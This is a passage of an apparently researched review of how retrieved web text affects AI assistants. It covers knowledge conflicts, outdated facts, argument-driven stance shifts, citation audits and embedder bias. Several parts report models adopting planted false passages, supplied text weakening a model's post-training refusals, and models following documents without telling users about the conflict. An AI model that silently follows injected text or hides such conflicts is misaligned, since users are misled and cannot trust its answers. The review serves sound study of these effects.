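*Prior dominance* is Or's term for cases in which the trained answer overrides a passage that contradicts it. The rate was 47% for GPT-4o-mini, 43% for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, and 33% to 35% for two smaller Qwen models. Or's method helps explain why these rates differ so much from the near-total deference in Jeripity Venkata's first condition. Software replaced the true answer in a passage with an invented name, much as Longpre and colleagues had done, so the rest of the passage could still point to the truth. An answer also counted as successful if its average probability was above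 5%, so a case could count as an override even if the model gave the passage's answer a much higher probability. The rates are useful for comparing models within the experiment, but the 47% is a poor estimate of how often an assistant would reject a real web page.

In a broader test, larger models did tend to rely more on memory, though this varied a lot between model families. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. The prompts covered six kinds of fact, including authors, company founders and official languages. Some small models followed the prompt only because they had no memorised answer to give, which is again the limitation of the memorisation ratio.

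When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models followed the text more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. How often a country is mentioned had a less consistent effect. Seventeen of the 31 models gave the memorised capital more often for frequently mentioned countries, but the largest model showed no such pattern.

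The wording of the question mattered more than either. One Qwen model gave the memorised capital 0% of the time in the ordinary question format and 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" for the model to complete. These tests used plain text completion rather than a chat format, so an assistant may be less erratic. Still, a 95-point change from phrasing is a reason to be wary of claims that a given model "trusts its sources" or "trusts its memory".

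Researchers have also looked inside models for the competition between memorised facts and supplied text. An *attention head* is a small component that carries information from one part of the text to another. According to research that Jeripity Venkata cites, some heads mainly bring in memorised facts and others mainly bring in facts from the supplied text. Fouilhé and colleagues describe later work in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the conflict between the two sources, so a developer may not be able to make a model reliably favour either source by adjusting one head.

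A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer leads at each one. Walters and colleagues did this for footballers who had changed clubs, with the player's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. In the cases that one small Qwen model got wrong, the new club led at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it near the final layer. The page had influenced the model without displacing the old answer. The prompt also contained a line naming the old club, so training was not the only influence favouring that answer.

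### Facts that have gone out of date

Most of these experiments used false passages, because it is easy to plant a false answer and see whether the model repeats it. With web search, people usually hope for the reverse, that a true page will replace the model's old belief. A model that easily follows false pages should also be easy to correct with true ones, but it needs something to help it tell them apart if it is to accept the true pages and reject the false ones.

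Knowledge from training helps a model reject false passages, but models usually lack it for recent events. GPT-5.1 adopted 43% of the false answers that Lai and Huang planted about events before the training cutoffs, and 92% of those about events after the cutoffs. The other four models tested on both groups also did worse on the newer events. The instruction was the same for both groups, to settle conflicts with the answer the model believed. The models seldom knew the right answer for newer events, so they had little knowledge to weigh against the passage.

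Sometimes a model has learned the new fact but still gives the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found this in four open models that were asked who held a given position. When a model had demonstrably learned the newer answer, stating the date at the start of the prompt recovered that answer 61% to 81% of the time. In such cases, stating the date may help more than retrieving a web page.

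A model can also search the web and still confirm an outdated claim. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. Luna ran one search that included Chriss's name, received 18 results and opened none of them. It then confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article on PayPal's website.

With its own search tool, Luna opened no page in 54% of the cases in which it searched, and answered from the short snippets in the results. Across all the models that worked from the fixed results, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. This doesn't prove that opening a page helps, since models may open pages more often for certain kinds of question. A smaller test provides better evidence. One Gemma model endorsed 14 of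 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the relevant page in the search results, and none of the 50 when the prompt contained the page. But providing the page doesn't always prevent errors, since a small Qwen model still made 8 in 49, down from 16.

### A law, a benchmark score and a salary

None of these experiments tested facts about AI separately, so what follows is inference. Suppose a government postpones part of an AI law after a model's training has ended. The training text contains years of commentary with the original date, so the model probably has a strong tendency to give that date. If it is shown an official notice of the delay, it should still give the new date in most cases. The larger risk is that the search returns old commentary, or that the model answers from a snippet containing the old date. A user who asks "Does the law start in August?" makes this more likely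 by including the old date in the question.

If a record score on an AI benchmark (a standard test of what models can do) is newer than the model's training, the model has no learned figure to correct and will probably accept the one on the page. It will probably also accept a wrong figure, or last year's record from a page that still calls it the latest. The evidence on fame is of little help here, because Jeripity Venkata studied stable facts and suggests that for changing facts, the number of revisions may matter more than fame.

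A reader may not notice when retrieved text overrides what a model learned in training. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five leading models documents that contradicted facts the models reliably got right on their own. In a multiple-choice test, only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Most often, the model followed the document without mentioning the conflict. For Gemini and two open models, the conflict appeared in the reasoning considerably more often than in the explanation the user would see. When an assistant doesn't mention a conflict, a reader who doesn't open the source can't tell whether it has replaced an old start date with the new one or the right date with a wrong one.

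At least one part of models' slant on AI is a factual error of this kind. In the matched comparison by Trabelsi and colleagues, models without search overestimated the pay of AI jobs by 11%. Looking up official wage figures would probably correct most of that error. But if a user asks for the five most promising careers without mentioning pay, the assistant may write the list without checking wages.

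## Do retrieved arguments change the position a model takes on a contested question?

Official records can show what AI jobs pay, but they can't settle whether AI is good for society. On a question like that, a web page can only give a model arguments, and models easily change their answers in response. In most experiments, the answer shifts towards the side that takes up more of the supplied text. Nearly all of this evidence comes from subjects other than AI. The main benchmark includes a question about AI, but the published results cover it only in the condition where the model is given no arguments.

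### Four mixes of arguments

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested models on 107 disputed issues from ProCon, a website where Encyclopaedia Britannica sets out the arguments on each side. The issues range from gun control to whether golf is a sport. They took 1,015 arguments from the site, all written by people.

ProCon's questions can lean one way, as in "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?", so the researchers had a model rewrite each one as a choice between two statements. For this question, the statements were that a vegetarian diet is beneficial and that it is not. The researchers used six wordings for each issue, three of which reversed the order of the statements. The prompts allowed only A or B as an answer.

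The models answered prompts that contained no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for each side. The researchers put the arguments directly into the prompt in random order, so the models did no searching. The models answered each version 15 times. Five models took the full test: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. To save money, the researchers tested two GPT-4o models and two Grok 3 models on only ten issues, chosen because the first five models disagreed strongly about them.

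Models generally shifted their stances toward the arguments they read, and shifted further when the arguments were more one-sided. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, split 50-50 on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal 100% of the time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against it.

### What the models chose without arguments

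Before reading any arguments, models took the same side in at least 95% of their answers in 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue (38.6%). Answers about AI were among the most one-sided. All five models that received the AI question chose "AI is beneficial for society" every time, in all six wordings.

The paper and its appendices do not report whether that 100% changed after the models read arguments. It may not have changed as the answers on statues did, because each of the five models had some issues on which even one-sided arguments changed nothing.

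The 100% result looks like more of the optimism that Trabelsi and colleagues found in career advice and salary estimates. But the models favoured the "pro" statement on most issues, from 58% for Gemini to 79% for the smaller Llama. The five models agreed almost completely on 21 issues and took the "pro" side on 19 of them, including cheerleading and Pokémon Go. Two of the six wordings also labelled the statements "in favor" and "against", and reversing the order of the statements doesn't remove those labels. Some of the support for AI may therefore come from a tendency to agree with the affirmative statement. Making "AI is harmful to society" the affirmative statement would help to distinguish this tendency from optimism about AI, but Triedman and Shmatikov report no such test.

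The statement is also very general. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared 66 models' answers to a Swiss political questionnaire with their votes on actual Swiss ballot proposals. The models looked centre-left on the questionnaire but centrist on the proposals. The paper suggests that a model that agrees with a principle may not support a related policy when it is presented with concrete trade-offs and counterarguments. Similarly, a model that always calls AI beneficial might still support a particular law to slow it down.

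Wording may account for some of the other figures. On medical marijuana, the five models averaged 83.3% (five-sixths) "pro" and differed little from one another. This would happen if one of the six wordings reversed every model's answer, or if the researchers' software swapped that wording's A and B when recording the answers.

### The open-mindedness score

Triedman and Shmatikov summarise the shifts in an *open-mindedness score* between 0 and 100. For one issue, it is

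score = (100 / 9) × Σ [*w* × |*p* − *p*₀| × *f*],

where the sum runs over the mixes of arguments. The share of "pro" answers is *p* with a given mix and *p*₀ without arguments. The weight *w* is 1 for a one-sided mix, 2 for a three-to-one mix and 3 for a balanced one. The last term, *f*, is 1 if the model's most common answer changed sides and 0 if it didn't. Dividing by 9 scales the result to the largest possible sum.

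In the paper's example, a model chooses the "pro" side 67% of the time without arguments and 14% of the time after a three-to-one mix against it. The most common answer has changed sides, so this mix contributes 2 × |0.14 − 0.67| × 1 = 1.06 to the sum, or about 12 points out of 100. (The paper's text defines *p* as the share of the most common answer, whichever side that is. Under that definition, a complete reversal from 100% "pro" to 100% "con" would count as no change, so the example must show the intended calculation.)

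Because of the term *f*, a shift in a model's answers counts toward the score only if the majority switches sides, which is a serious problem for anyone interested in missing viewpoints. Suppose a model calls AI beneficial 100% of the time without arguments and 55% of the time after reading three critics and one supporter. The critics' position has risen from none of the answers to almost half, but the contribution to the score is zero because the majority still takes the original side. A model that goes from 51% to 49% with the same mix of arguments contributes 0.04. On an issue that starts at 100%, as AI does, arguments have to change about half the answers before the score changes.

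The absolute scores are also misleading because they can make models look more stubborn than they are. On the full test, scores ran from 5.19 for the larger Llama to 7.14 for Claude Opus 4, and Grok 3 had the highest score on the ten-issue test, at 10.58. To score 100, a model that starts on the "pro" side would have to switch to "con" even after reading only "pro" arguments. A model that always followed the majority of the arguments, and kept its original answer when the numbers were equal, would score (1 + 2) / 9, or 33. The scores can rank models, but the raw percentages better show how far arguments moved them.

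### One argument against several

When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, it opposed the law in 100% of its answers. Adding a single argument in favour cut that to 6.7%. For eight of the nine models, a single dissenting argument moved the stance by more than 50% on at least one issue.

Llama's answer favoured the law even though most of the arguments it was given opposed it. This seems encouraging for the restoration claim, since one good page among several might be enough to bring back a neglected view. But Llama may have already favoured the law, so that one supporting argument was enough to return it to its prior. The paper gives no starting figure for Llama on this issue, so this is a guess. If it is right, the result also supports the steering claim, and a lone argument against the model's prior might have much less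 effect.

Haiku showed a similar imbalance on removing statues, even though its unprompted answers were evenly split. Adding one argument for removal to the case against it cut opposition from 97.2% to 59.4%, while adding one argument against removal to the case for it cut support only from 100% to 93.3%. The arguments for removal may have been better. A model whose unprompted answers are evenly split may also be easier to move in one direction than the other, which a test with search switched off wouldn't detect.

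Occasionally, a model shifted away from the position the arguments supported. One-sided arguments against banning TikTok made the smaller Llama 12.2% more favourable to a ban. Most such shifts were small, with averages between 1.1% and 6.1% for the four models that showed them, and the smallest may be random variation.

Claude Opus 4 had 26 of these shifts, far more than any other model, mainly because it often refused to choose a side when the prompt contained no arguments. It refused 83.3% of the time on gun control, 68.9% on sanctuary cities and 37.8% on abortion. The refusals almost vanished when the prompt contained arguments, even with equal numbers for each side. A balanced set gives no obvious reason to prefer either side, so persuasion is a poor explanation. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained the model to avoid political opinions. In that case, supplied text can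 weaken a restriction from post-training even when it contains nothing new to the model.

### Newer models and longer texts

The models tested in *MILLSTONE* are now old, but a similar experiment on newer ones gave similar results. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and four other models 210 questions on 42 disputed topics, in areas such as public policy and the ethics of technology. For each question, search software picked five documents from a fixed collection, and the model wrote a short answer. Another model classified each answer as supportive (+1), neutral (0) or opposed (−1). The stance score is the average of these values, so a score of +0.37 means that supportive answers outnumbered opposed ones by 37 percentage points.

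The researchers added model-written documents that were factually accurate but argued for only one side. Without them, Opus 4.8 scored +0.04. Two supportive documents per topic raised its score to +0.12, and seven raised it to +0.37. Two opposing documents lowered it to −0.13, and seven lowered it to −0.33. Seven documents made up 18.9% of the disputed-issue material on an average topic, but the search software ranked them highly. In the supportive case, an average of 1.7 of the five documents the model read were added ones.

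The researchers then tried to correct this by using software to select two supportive documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, and by prompting the model to weigh the best evidence on both sides. The table shows the scores with seven added documents per topic.

| Model | Supportive documents added | Same, with remedy | Opposing documents added | Same, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.37 | +0.02 | −0.33 | +0.02 |
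| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.37 | +0.06 | −0.42 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.32 | +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.44 | +0.05 | −0.35 | −0.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.50 | +0.06 | −0.31 | +0.04 |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of documents. The instruction to be fair didn't supply the arguments the model was missing, and when Opus 4.8 received that instruction but kept the original five documents, its scores were still +0.26 and −0.29.

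The last four models in the table all read the same documents, so comparing them roughly tests the steering claim. Opposing documents moved Gemma much less than the other three, so something in the model affected the result. That may have been a prior, but the models differ in many other ways. A score near zero can also result from opposite leanings on different topics that cancel out.

These shifts are probably larger than an ordinary assistant would show, because the prompt told the models to use only the supplied documents. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, that kind of instruction made models follow even false documents almost every time.

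Models may also be more easily persuaded by users on one political side than on the other. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that, in multi-turn debates, models were more likely to adopt the positions of left-leaning users than those of right-leaning users. This held when the researchers varied the user's politics separately from the position the user argued for. Adapting the models to different political material could substantially change the pattern. A developer who changes the training text might therefore change which arguments a model later accepts, as well as what it says unprompted. The effect may be weaker when a model reads web pages than when it debates a user.

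### Comparisons with search on and off

None of these experiments used live web search. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It asked six models for their positions on 51 political questions, had them read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive writers, and then asked again. The share of positions that changed ranged from 6.7% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 27.2% (Grok 4), usually in the direction of the text. When the models instead researched the same works on the web, 1.7% to 10.8% of positions changed.

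Geng and colleagues think the difference arises because research software tends to keep short excerpts and summaries rather than whole texts. If so, reading the web this way gives an assistant some protection against one-sided sources, but also makes it less likely to take in an unfamiliar argument fully. The models researched a named work rather than the political question itself, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone asks an assistant about gun control and it looks for arguments. Stated positions may also understate the effect, since GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions after research but 9.9% of its choices in practical tasks that implied a position.

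In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked four leading models, with search on and off, to recommend a party to invented voters in Japan's 2026 general election. Most of the voters gave an opinion on one policy. A left-leaning opinion raised the chance that GPT-5.4 would recommend the Communist Party by 56 percentage points with search and 60 without. The increases were 43 points with search and 42 without for Claude Opus 4.6, and 46 and 40 for Grok 4.20.

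Search had almost no effect on that pattern, but it changed other results a great deal. With search on, a right-leaning opinion made Grok 33 points less likely to recommend the conservative Liberal Democratic Party, but with search off it made Grok 29 points more likely to do so. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to recommend a party to 96 of 100 voters without search, but with search it recommended one to most of the voters who had an opinion. Two smaller models leaned much less towards the Communist Party without search.

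Miyazaki and Hall trace that lean to the party's website, which is unusually open to AI crawlers, while many Japanese news outlets block them. The lean persisted in the leading models with search off, so search alone can't explain it. The models may also have picked it up from the same pages in their training text. In that case, a web search would bring up the same kind of material that produced the lean.

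These numbers warrant caution. The researchers measured each leading model's effects against only four voters who gave no opinion, and they ran this part five weeks after the election, when a search could find the election results. Matching a voter to a party is also a different task from taking a position.

No published study appears to have compared the same assistant's positions on contested questions about AI with web search on and off. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* excludes web search because search involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources.

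### Restored viewpoints, or whatever arrives first?

A model that changes its answer after reading an argument can evidently use that argument, even if it never raised it unprompted. On this reading, such changes support the restoration claim. But they also mean that whoever supplies the text can set the answer. Triedman and Shmatikov describe their score as a measure of how open a model is to manipulation. Because they shuffled the arguments, their averages also do not show any advantage a real search might give to the page it returns first.

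One experiment by Geng and colleagues suggests that models may change position without being given an argument. The researchers blacked out the sentences in the long political texts that were closest in meaning to each survey question. Grok 4 changed 90% of its positions on a set of ten questions after reading three conservative works, whether or not the 200 most relevant sentences were blacked out. The experiment covered only Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and its method for finding relevant sentences was crude. Still, the models seem to have responded to the general outlook of the text, which is hard to describe as recovering a lost viewpoint.

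A change of position is a poor measure of whether a missing viewpoint has been restored. Suppose a model calls AI beneficial in every answer, reads five critics, and then calls AI harmful in every answer. It has only replaced one viewpoint with another. If the model instead keeps its position but now explains the critics' best argument, it has restored a viewpoint, but a test that accepts only A or B would record no change.

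Yang and colleagues found something like the second case. When they tried their remedy on the original collection, with no one-sided documents added, Opus 4.8's average stance hardly changed, from +0.04 to +0.03. But another model's rating of how well the answers covered the arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5.

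## Which viewpoints does the web return to the assistant?

An assistant can retrieve a missing viewpoint only if someone has published it, the search engine has indexed the page, and the page ranks high enough for the model to see it. Triedman and Shmatikov bypassed these steps by choosing the arguments their models read.

Researchers have audited which sites commercial assistants cite, mostly for questions about news, politics, health and the environment. They have rarely recorded which other sites the assistants could have cited, so it is hard to tell whether a skew in the citations came from the search or was already present on the web. There is even less evidence on questions about AI.

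### What commercial assistants cite

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 24,069 conversations from AI Search Arena, a website where people ask two assistants the same question and pick the better answer. The conversations took place between March and May 2025 and involved 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, a company that makes an AI search engine. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news outlets.

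Yang scored each outlet's politics by looking at who shares its articles among 1.5 million US Twitter users whose voter registration is known. Scores run from −1, for outlets shared mainly by Democrats, to +1, for outlets shared mainly by Republicans. Yang called an outlet left-leaning below −0.33 and right-leaning above 0.33, which puts the *New York Times* and CNN in the centre. The table gives proportions of news citations.

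| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Outlets with high quality ratings | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| The 20 most cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |

Reuters received almost 23% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and the Associated Press received another 12%. Models from the same company cited similar outlets, while models from different companies often had little overlap, so the choice of assistant strongly affects which news a user gets. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets had a detectable effect on which answer users preferred.

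### Why a lopsided share may not be a bias

The shares alone can't establish what Yang calls a "pronounced liberal bias", and the companies' ranking depends on how one compares the shares. Google's models have the largest gap between left-leaning and right-leaning shares, at 25.5 percentage points, but OpenAI's have the highest ratio, with about 48 left-leaning citations for every right-leaning one, compared with 33 for Google and 20 for Perplexity.

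Yang's data covers the pages that assistants cited but not the ones they passed over, so it doesn't show whether the imbalance in citations was already present in the pages they chose from. Suppose a search finds 100 relevant news pages, 24 from left-leaning outlets, one from a right-leaning outlet and 75 from the centre. An assistant that picked among them at random would produce roughly Perplexity's figures without favouring either side. If the search had found 24 pages from each side, the same citations would mean that something had removed nearly all the right-leaning pages.

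Yang suggests that the pattern comes mainly from the AI systems, because the question's topic made little difference. But the topic would also make little difference if right-leaning outlets were scarce in the index on every topic. The preference for highly rated outlets could also explain part of the pattern if raters give right-leaning outlets lower marks on average.

Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, did use baselines. In the week before the 2024 European Parliament election, they used automated browsers in five countries to enter neutral queries, such as "european parliament parties", into four search engines. They put similar questions to Copilot, which could search the web, and to ChatGPT, which could not in this test. They counted how often the results named parties and politicians from each part of the political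 spectrum, and compared the counts with the previous election, current polls and press coverage.

The radical right's share of political mentions in Google's results was 32 percentage points above its 2019 election result, 30 points above its polling and 17 points above its share of press coverage. The press gave these parties more attention than their support would predict, which accounts for about 13 of the 30 points. Damião and colleagues suggest several explanations for the other 17, including demand from searchers and better search optimisation by some parties, but they couldn't test them. ChatGPT also named the radical right more often than polls would predict, though no more often than the press did.

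Before the US presidential election, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters, or 62% if the economy is excluded. Answers from Microsoft's Copilot closely resembled the more balanced results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. This suggests that a search engine's ranking can carry over into an assistant's answers, but the sample was only 205 answers from two assistants across two elections.

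Yang counted who published each page and found mostly centrist and left-leaning sources. Damião and colleagues counted whom each page mentioned and found too much of the radical right. Both results can hold because a left-leaning newspaper's attack on a radical-right party adds to both counts. Similarly, an article that mocks the idea of an AI pause still names the people who want one. To find out whether search restores the case for slowing AI down, a researcher would have to read the pages for their arguments and choose a baseline for how often that case should appear. Public opinion polls, surveys of AI researchers and press coverage would each give a different baseline.

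### A few familiar websites and many obscure ones

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) looked beyond news by giving ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions that people had asked about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different sources on 7,675 websites, with a Gini index of 0.68.

Economists use the Gini index to measure inequality of income. Here it measures how unequally websites share the citations. It is 0 when every website gets the same number, and it approaches 1 when one website out of many gets nearly all of them. For *U* websites with citation counts *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and a mean count of *x̄*, the index is

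*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*U*²*x̄*).

If four websites get five citations each, all the differences are zero, so *G* is 0. If one website gets 17 citations and the other three get one each, the differences add up to 96, counting each pair twice. The denominator is 2 × 16 × 5 = 160, so *G* is 0.6.

An assistant can have a higher index and still draw on a wider set of sources. If it cites four websites five times each, and then adds four new websites with one citation each, *G* rises from 0 to 0.33. In Yang's audit, Perplexity's index for news outlets was 0.77 and Google's was 0.69, although Perplexity's top 20 outlets took a smaller share of its citations. Perplexity's models cited 1,430 outlets, many of them only once or twice, while Google's cited 881. The index also leaves out websites that an assistant never cited, and it counts ten websites that repeat the same press release as ten.

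In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, the 25 most cited websites received 23.8% of the citations. Wikipedia received the most, and government sites received a third of the citations within this group. Most of the websites in the audit (59%) received a single citation.

AI wrote many of the less familiar pages. The researchers ran text from 19,154 of the sources through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classed about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 7.3% for ChatGPT, 9.4% for Perplexity, 14.7% for Gemini and 27.8% for Copilot. Only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources came from the 25 most cited websites.

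The true share is probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 machine-written ones, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated sources cited here, about 23% of all the cited sources would be AI-generated.

A machine-written page may contain the same slant that search is meant to correct, even if the page is accurate and well written in other respects. A chatbot-written article on AI careers, for example, could easily repeat the inflated salaries that Trabelsi and colleagues found. An assistant that cited the article would appear to have confirmed its prior from an outside source. The audit included no questions about AI, so it is unclear how often this happens.

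### How ranking by similarity can favour one side

Many search systems use an *embedding model*, or embedder, to find relevant documents. The embedder turns each text into a list of numbers called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system does this for its documents in advance and for the query when it arrives. It then ranks the documents, often by cosine similarity:

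cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

Here *q* is the query's vector and *d* is a document's. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

An invented example with two-number vectors shows how a slant can enter, though real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers without simple labels. The first number measures how much a text is about AI policy, and the second measures its support for a slowdown. A page in favour of a slowdown has the vector (1, 0.6), and a page against it has (1, −0.6). A neutral query, (1, 0), has a similarity of 0.86 to both pages. If the query's vector is (1, 0.2), the similarities become 0.94 and 0.74. In a large collection, pages in favour would then fill the top of the list. The extra 0.2 could come from slanted wording in the query, or from an embedder that places neutral wording closer to one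 side.

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, tested the embedder's own lean with 200 questions on US political controversies, each with a liberal and a conservative answer. A small embedder retrieved the closest document from a collection of political texts, and a language model read it and chose an answer. The researchers scored lean as the share of conservative documents or answers minus the share of liberal ones. The embedder scored −0.43, a liberal lean, but the method can't separate the embedder's lean from any lean in the collection.

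They then retrained the embedder to different degrees and connected 20 versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, to six language models. The lean of the answers rose roughly in a straight line with the lean of the embedder:

*R* = *sE* + *L* + *ε*

*R* is the lean of the answers, *E* is the lean of the embedder, and *L* is the lean of the language model without documents. The sensitivity *s* measures how strongly the model responds to a change in the embedder, and *ε* covers other influences, such as the documents' relevance. Sensitivity was lower in the political test than in a parallel test on gender, and it differed between models.

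Balanced documents did not always produce balanced answers. Llama 3.1 8B leaned heavily liberal on its own, and its answers were balanced only when the embedder's lean was +0.40. If every document took a side, that would mean 70 conservative documents for every 30 liberal ones. The larger Llama 3.1 405B needed a lean of only +0.04, an almost even mix. A developer who tunes a search system to be fair with one model may therefore have to retune it for another.

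Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, kept the collection balanced and varied the political leaning of the query. The collection held about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning and right-leaning sources on each story. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries. The queries in each pair covered the same aspect of the same story but leaned in opposite directions. For example, one query asked whether a higher minimum wage was a fair way to reduce inequality, and the other asked whether it would distribute job losses unfairly. All five embedding models returned more articles from sources that shared the query's leaning, as did an older method that matches words.

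The effect was small. Switching from the left-leaning query to the right-leaning one replaced one left-leaning article in the first ten results with a right-leaning one for roughly every four to nine query pairs. Real questions from Reddit showed the same tendency, but for two of the embedders, differences in vocabulary and topic could explain it.

Neither study tested Google or Bing, which combine similarity with many other signals. The results still suggest that an embedder can add a slant even when the collection is balanced and the language model has no slant. The assistant also writes most of the queries, so a small slant in their wording could recur over a long search.

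### Who writes about AI

Researchers have measured the tone of press coverage of AI, but they don't seem to have counted how many of the pages assistants retrieve about AI come from AI companies, newspapers, universities or campaign groups.

Yang's audit comes closest, because AI was a common topic among its users. The more a question resembled the typical AI question, the more of its news citations went to highly rated outlets, while the shares going to left-leaning and right-leaning outlets didn't detectably change. This is weak evidence about the AI debate. The keywords for the topic include "API", "data" and "code", so many of these questions were probably practical ones. An outlet's popularity with Democrats is also a poor guide to its view of AI regulation. Yang left 60% of all citations unclassified, a group that probably includes most company blogs and campaign sites.

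The best evidence on press coverage comes from *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), a study of 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The researchers used two language models to identify the moral of each article, then grouped the morals into types, such as caution and innovation. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to carry a cautionary moral.

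Most of that gap reflects the generally negative tone of North American news. Adjusting for negative tone reduced the gap to 5.0 points, and North American outlets were more negative about other subjects (41% of articles) than about AI (33%). Whatever the cause, an assistant that retrieves mainly North American news will probably find more worry about AI than one that retrieves mainly Indian news. Assistants do differ in the news they retrieve. In Yang's audit, Google's models cited the Indian site indiatimes.com more than any other outlet. But the articles in the news comparison are now more than two years old, and the models that identified their morals may have had a slant on AI themselves.

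The press also gets much of its material from AI companies. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) reports that US companies were prominent in the coverage and that product news dominated, especially in specialist technology outlets. It links uncritical articles to reporters who are short of time and rely on public relations material. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) instead emphasises that reporters are structurally independent of the companies, and that many entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, rest on newspaper articles. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a search about a new model may return rewritten announcements while a search about harms from the same model returns investigations.

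### Publishers that keep assistants out

Websites can refuse crawlers, the programs that collect pages, by naming them in a public file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined these files on 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, classified by Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. They found that 60.0% of the reputable sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

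These numbers overstate the contrast, because some websites block crawlers without listing them in robots.txt. When the researchers requested pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites blocked the requests.

AI companies often use separate crawlers for training and for search. If a newspaper blocks only the training crawler, its arguments may be missing from the model but can still reach an answer through search. If it blocks both, search can't restore them. FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent* reviewed large publishers and found that 39 fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler and 16 fully blocked its search crawler. At least 23 of those 39 therefore didn't fully block the search crawler.

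A count by the marketing company BuzzStream is less encouraging. It found that, of 100 top news sites in the US and UK, 79% blocked at least one training crawler and 71% blocked at least one crawler that fetches pages for live answers, according to Search Engine Journal. A site that blocks one company's live crawler may still allow another's, so any given assistant may be blocked by fewer than 71% of the sites.

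Publishers will soon find it easier to refuse the use of their work for AI training. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have announced support for a single robots.txt signal that covers all of them, according to ITmedia NEWS's *AI学習への利用拒否をrobots.txtで一括指定へ OpenAIやGoogleなどが対応表明* (2026). If many publishers use it but stay open to search, more journalism will reach models only through retrieval, and the restoration claim will matter more.

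Blocking and licensing can visibly affect answers. *Revealed* (2026), from the British think tank IPPR, describes a small test of four AI tools on 100 news queries. ChatGPT cited the *Guardian*, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers, and never cited the BBC, which has tried to block AI companies. OpenAI told City AM that it respects such choices by publishers (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*). But the OpenAI licence can't be the only reason for the *Guardian*'s prominence, because Gemini cited it in 53% of answers.

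Some AI tools did cite the BBC. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited it for 52.5% of the queries that produced a summary, and Perplexity cited it for 36% of queries. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, notes that Perplexity cited the BBC even though the BBC blocks its crawlers.

Google's supply of news may shrink too. In June 2026, the UK's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews without losing their search ranking, and Google plans to offer the same controls worldwide (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). Google had until December 3 to give UK publishers data on clicks, and some publishers were waiting for that data before deciding whether to opt out (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*).

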